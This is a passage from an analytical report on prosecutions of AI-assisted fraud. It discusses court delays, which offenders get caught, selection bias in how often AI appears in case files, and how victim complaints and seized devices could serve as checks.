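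These intervals distort the picture that verdicts give at any one time. Suppose local cases take one year and cross-border cases take four. Verdicts reached by the end of 2026 would then cover local frauds committed up to the end of 2025, but cross-border frauds only up to the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The courts would not yet have decided any cross-border fraud case from the period when cheap AI tools were widely available.

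The delay also makes it hard to test whether Europol's "velocity gap" has led to the slow cases involving more AI than the quick ones. The slowest case in the table, that of Nimo and Ashong, has the weakest evidence of a deepfake.

### Who gets caught

Three of the five convicted people, Wu, Nimo and Ashong, handled money in the country where they lived. The people who deceived the victims were abroad, and the courts did not try them. Sanchez was also local, but he ran his own fraud. Only Nazarenko was both an organiser and a foreigner, and he was the only one the United States had to extradite.

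American fraud cases without AI often follow the same pattern. The Justice Department (2026) listed seven people sentenced for their part in a transnational telemarketing fraud. Six lived in New York City and one in Florida. Daren Li received 20 years for his part in the Cambodian investment fraud. According to the Justice Department, eight of his co-conspirators pleaded guilty, but he was the first defendant sentenced who had been directly involved in receiving the victims' money. In Hong Kong, a man described as a "foot soldier" got 12 months for trying to buy a bank account from an undercover officer.

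Some of the men caught also seem to have been careless. Wu collected cash in person, Ashong spent laundered money on designer goods, and Saini flew to the country whose residents he was defrauding. But careful offenders who escape do not appear in court files, so these men cannot be compared with them. Some may have had roles that exposed them, since even a careful courier has to go to the victim's door.

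In the pending cases in Taipei, Hong Kong and South Korea, by contrast, the accused include the alleged leaders. Spanish police arrested Soall in June 2026 and Hazan in August, and British police arrested Sheetrit in September. All three allegedly took part in the deception itself. Extradition has also worked in frauds without AI. Poland extradited Shilkloper, who had helped run a fake brokerage, and he became the first of three defendants to be sentenced, according to the Justice Department.

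Organisers abroad can end up in court several years later if they are in a country that extradites suspects, but they are much less likely to if they stay where the police will not or cannot act.

Most frauds never reach court. American police and prosecutors took action in more than 400 scam cases against more than 800 defendants between March and November 2026, according to the Justice Department (2026). The department also cited a Gallup poll in which 10% of American adults said that they or someone in their household had experienced a scam in the past year, which would be more than 25 million people. One defendant can have thousands of victims, but many small frauds also go unpursued because they are too minor for federal agents and too technical for local police. A bill that passed the House in September would let local forces spend existing federal grants on such cases (Reddick, 2026,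 *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools*).

How often AI appears in case files depends partly on which offenders are caught. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all frauds use AI and that courts convict 90 couriers and launderers and ten callers. AI appears in 2% of the couriers' and launderers' files, and in half of the callers' files, because their devices reveal it whenever it was used. About seven of the 100 files will mention AI. If better extradition changed the mix to 30 callers and 70 launderers, the number would rise to about 16 without any change in how criminals worked. If the New York trio and the Taipei defendants are convicted, the court record will show this kind of increase.

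Selection can also work in the other direction, because prosecutors may choose a newsworthy deepfake case over a duller fraud of the same size.

### Complaints and seized devices as a check

Victims can file complaints wherever the offender lives, so complaints could provide a useful check on the court cases. The two differ sharply in the types of fraud they show. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses reported to IC3 in 2025, and business email compromise for 3%. In the table of cases, more than 70% of the roughly $178 million in losses comes from the New York indictment, which concerns impersonated executives. Because a single set of arrests has changed the distribution of losses this much, the mix of cases reveals little about the mix of frauds.

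Evidence from searches agrees better with the complaints, at least for distress scams. In the complaints, these scams account for under 1% of AI-related losses, and public accounts of the Boston and Montreal searches mention no cloning software. The agreement is somewhat informative because the two sources have different limits, with complaints depending on what victims notice and searches on whom the police can reach. But the grandparent-scam gangs' messages and the raids date from 2024 or earlier, while the complaints are from 2025.

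The FBI could provide a much better check. Its director, Kash Patel, said in November 2026 that its operation against scam centres had seized more than 14,000 digital devices. Examiners could search a random sample of 300 for voice-cloning and face-swap software. If they found none, the share of all the seized devices with such software would probably be below 1%, and if they found it on 60, the share would probably be between 15% and 25%.
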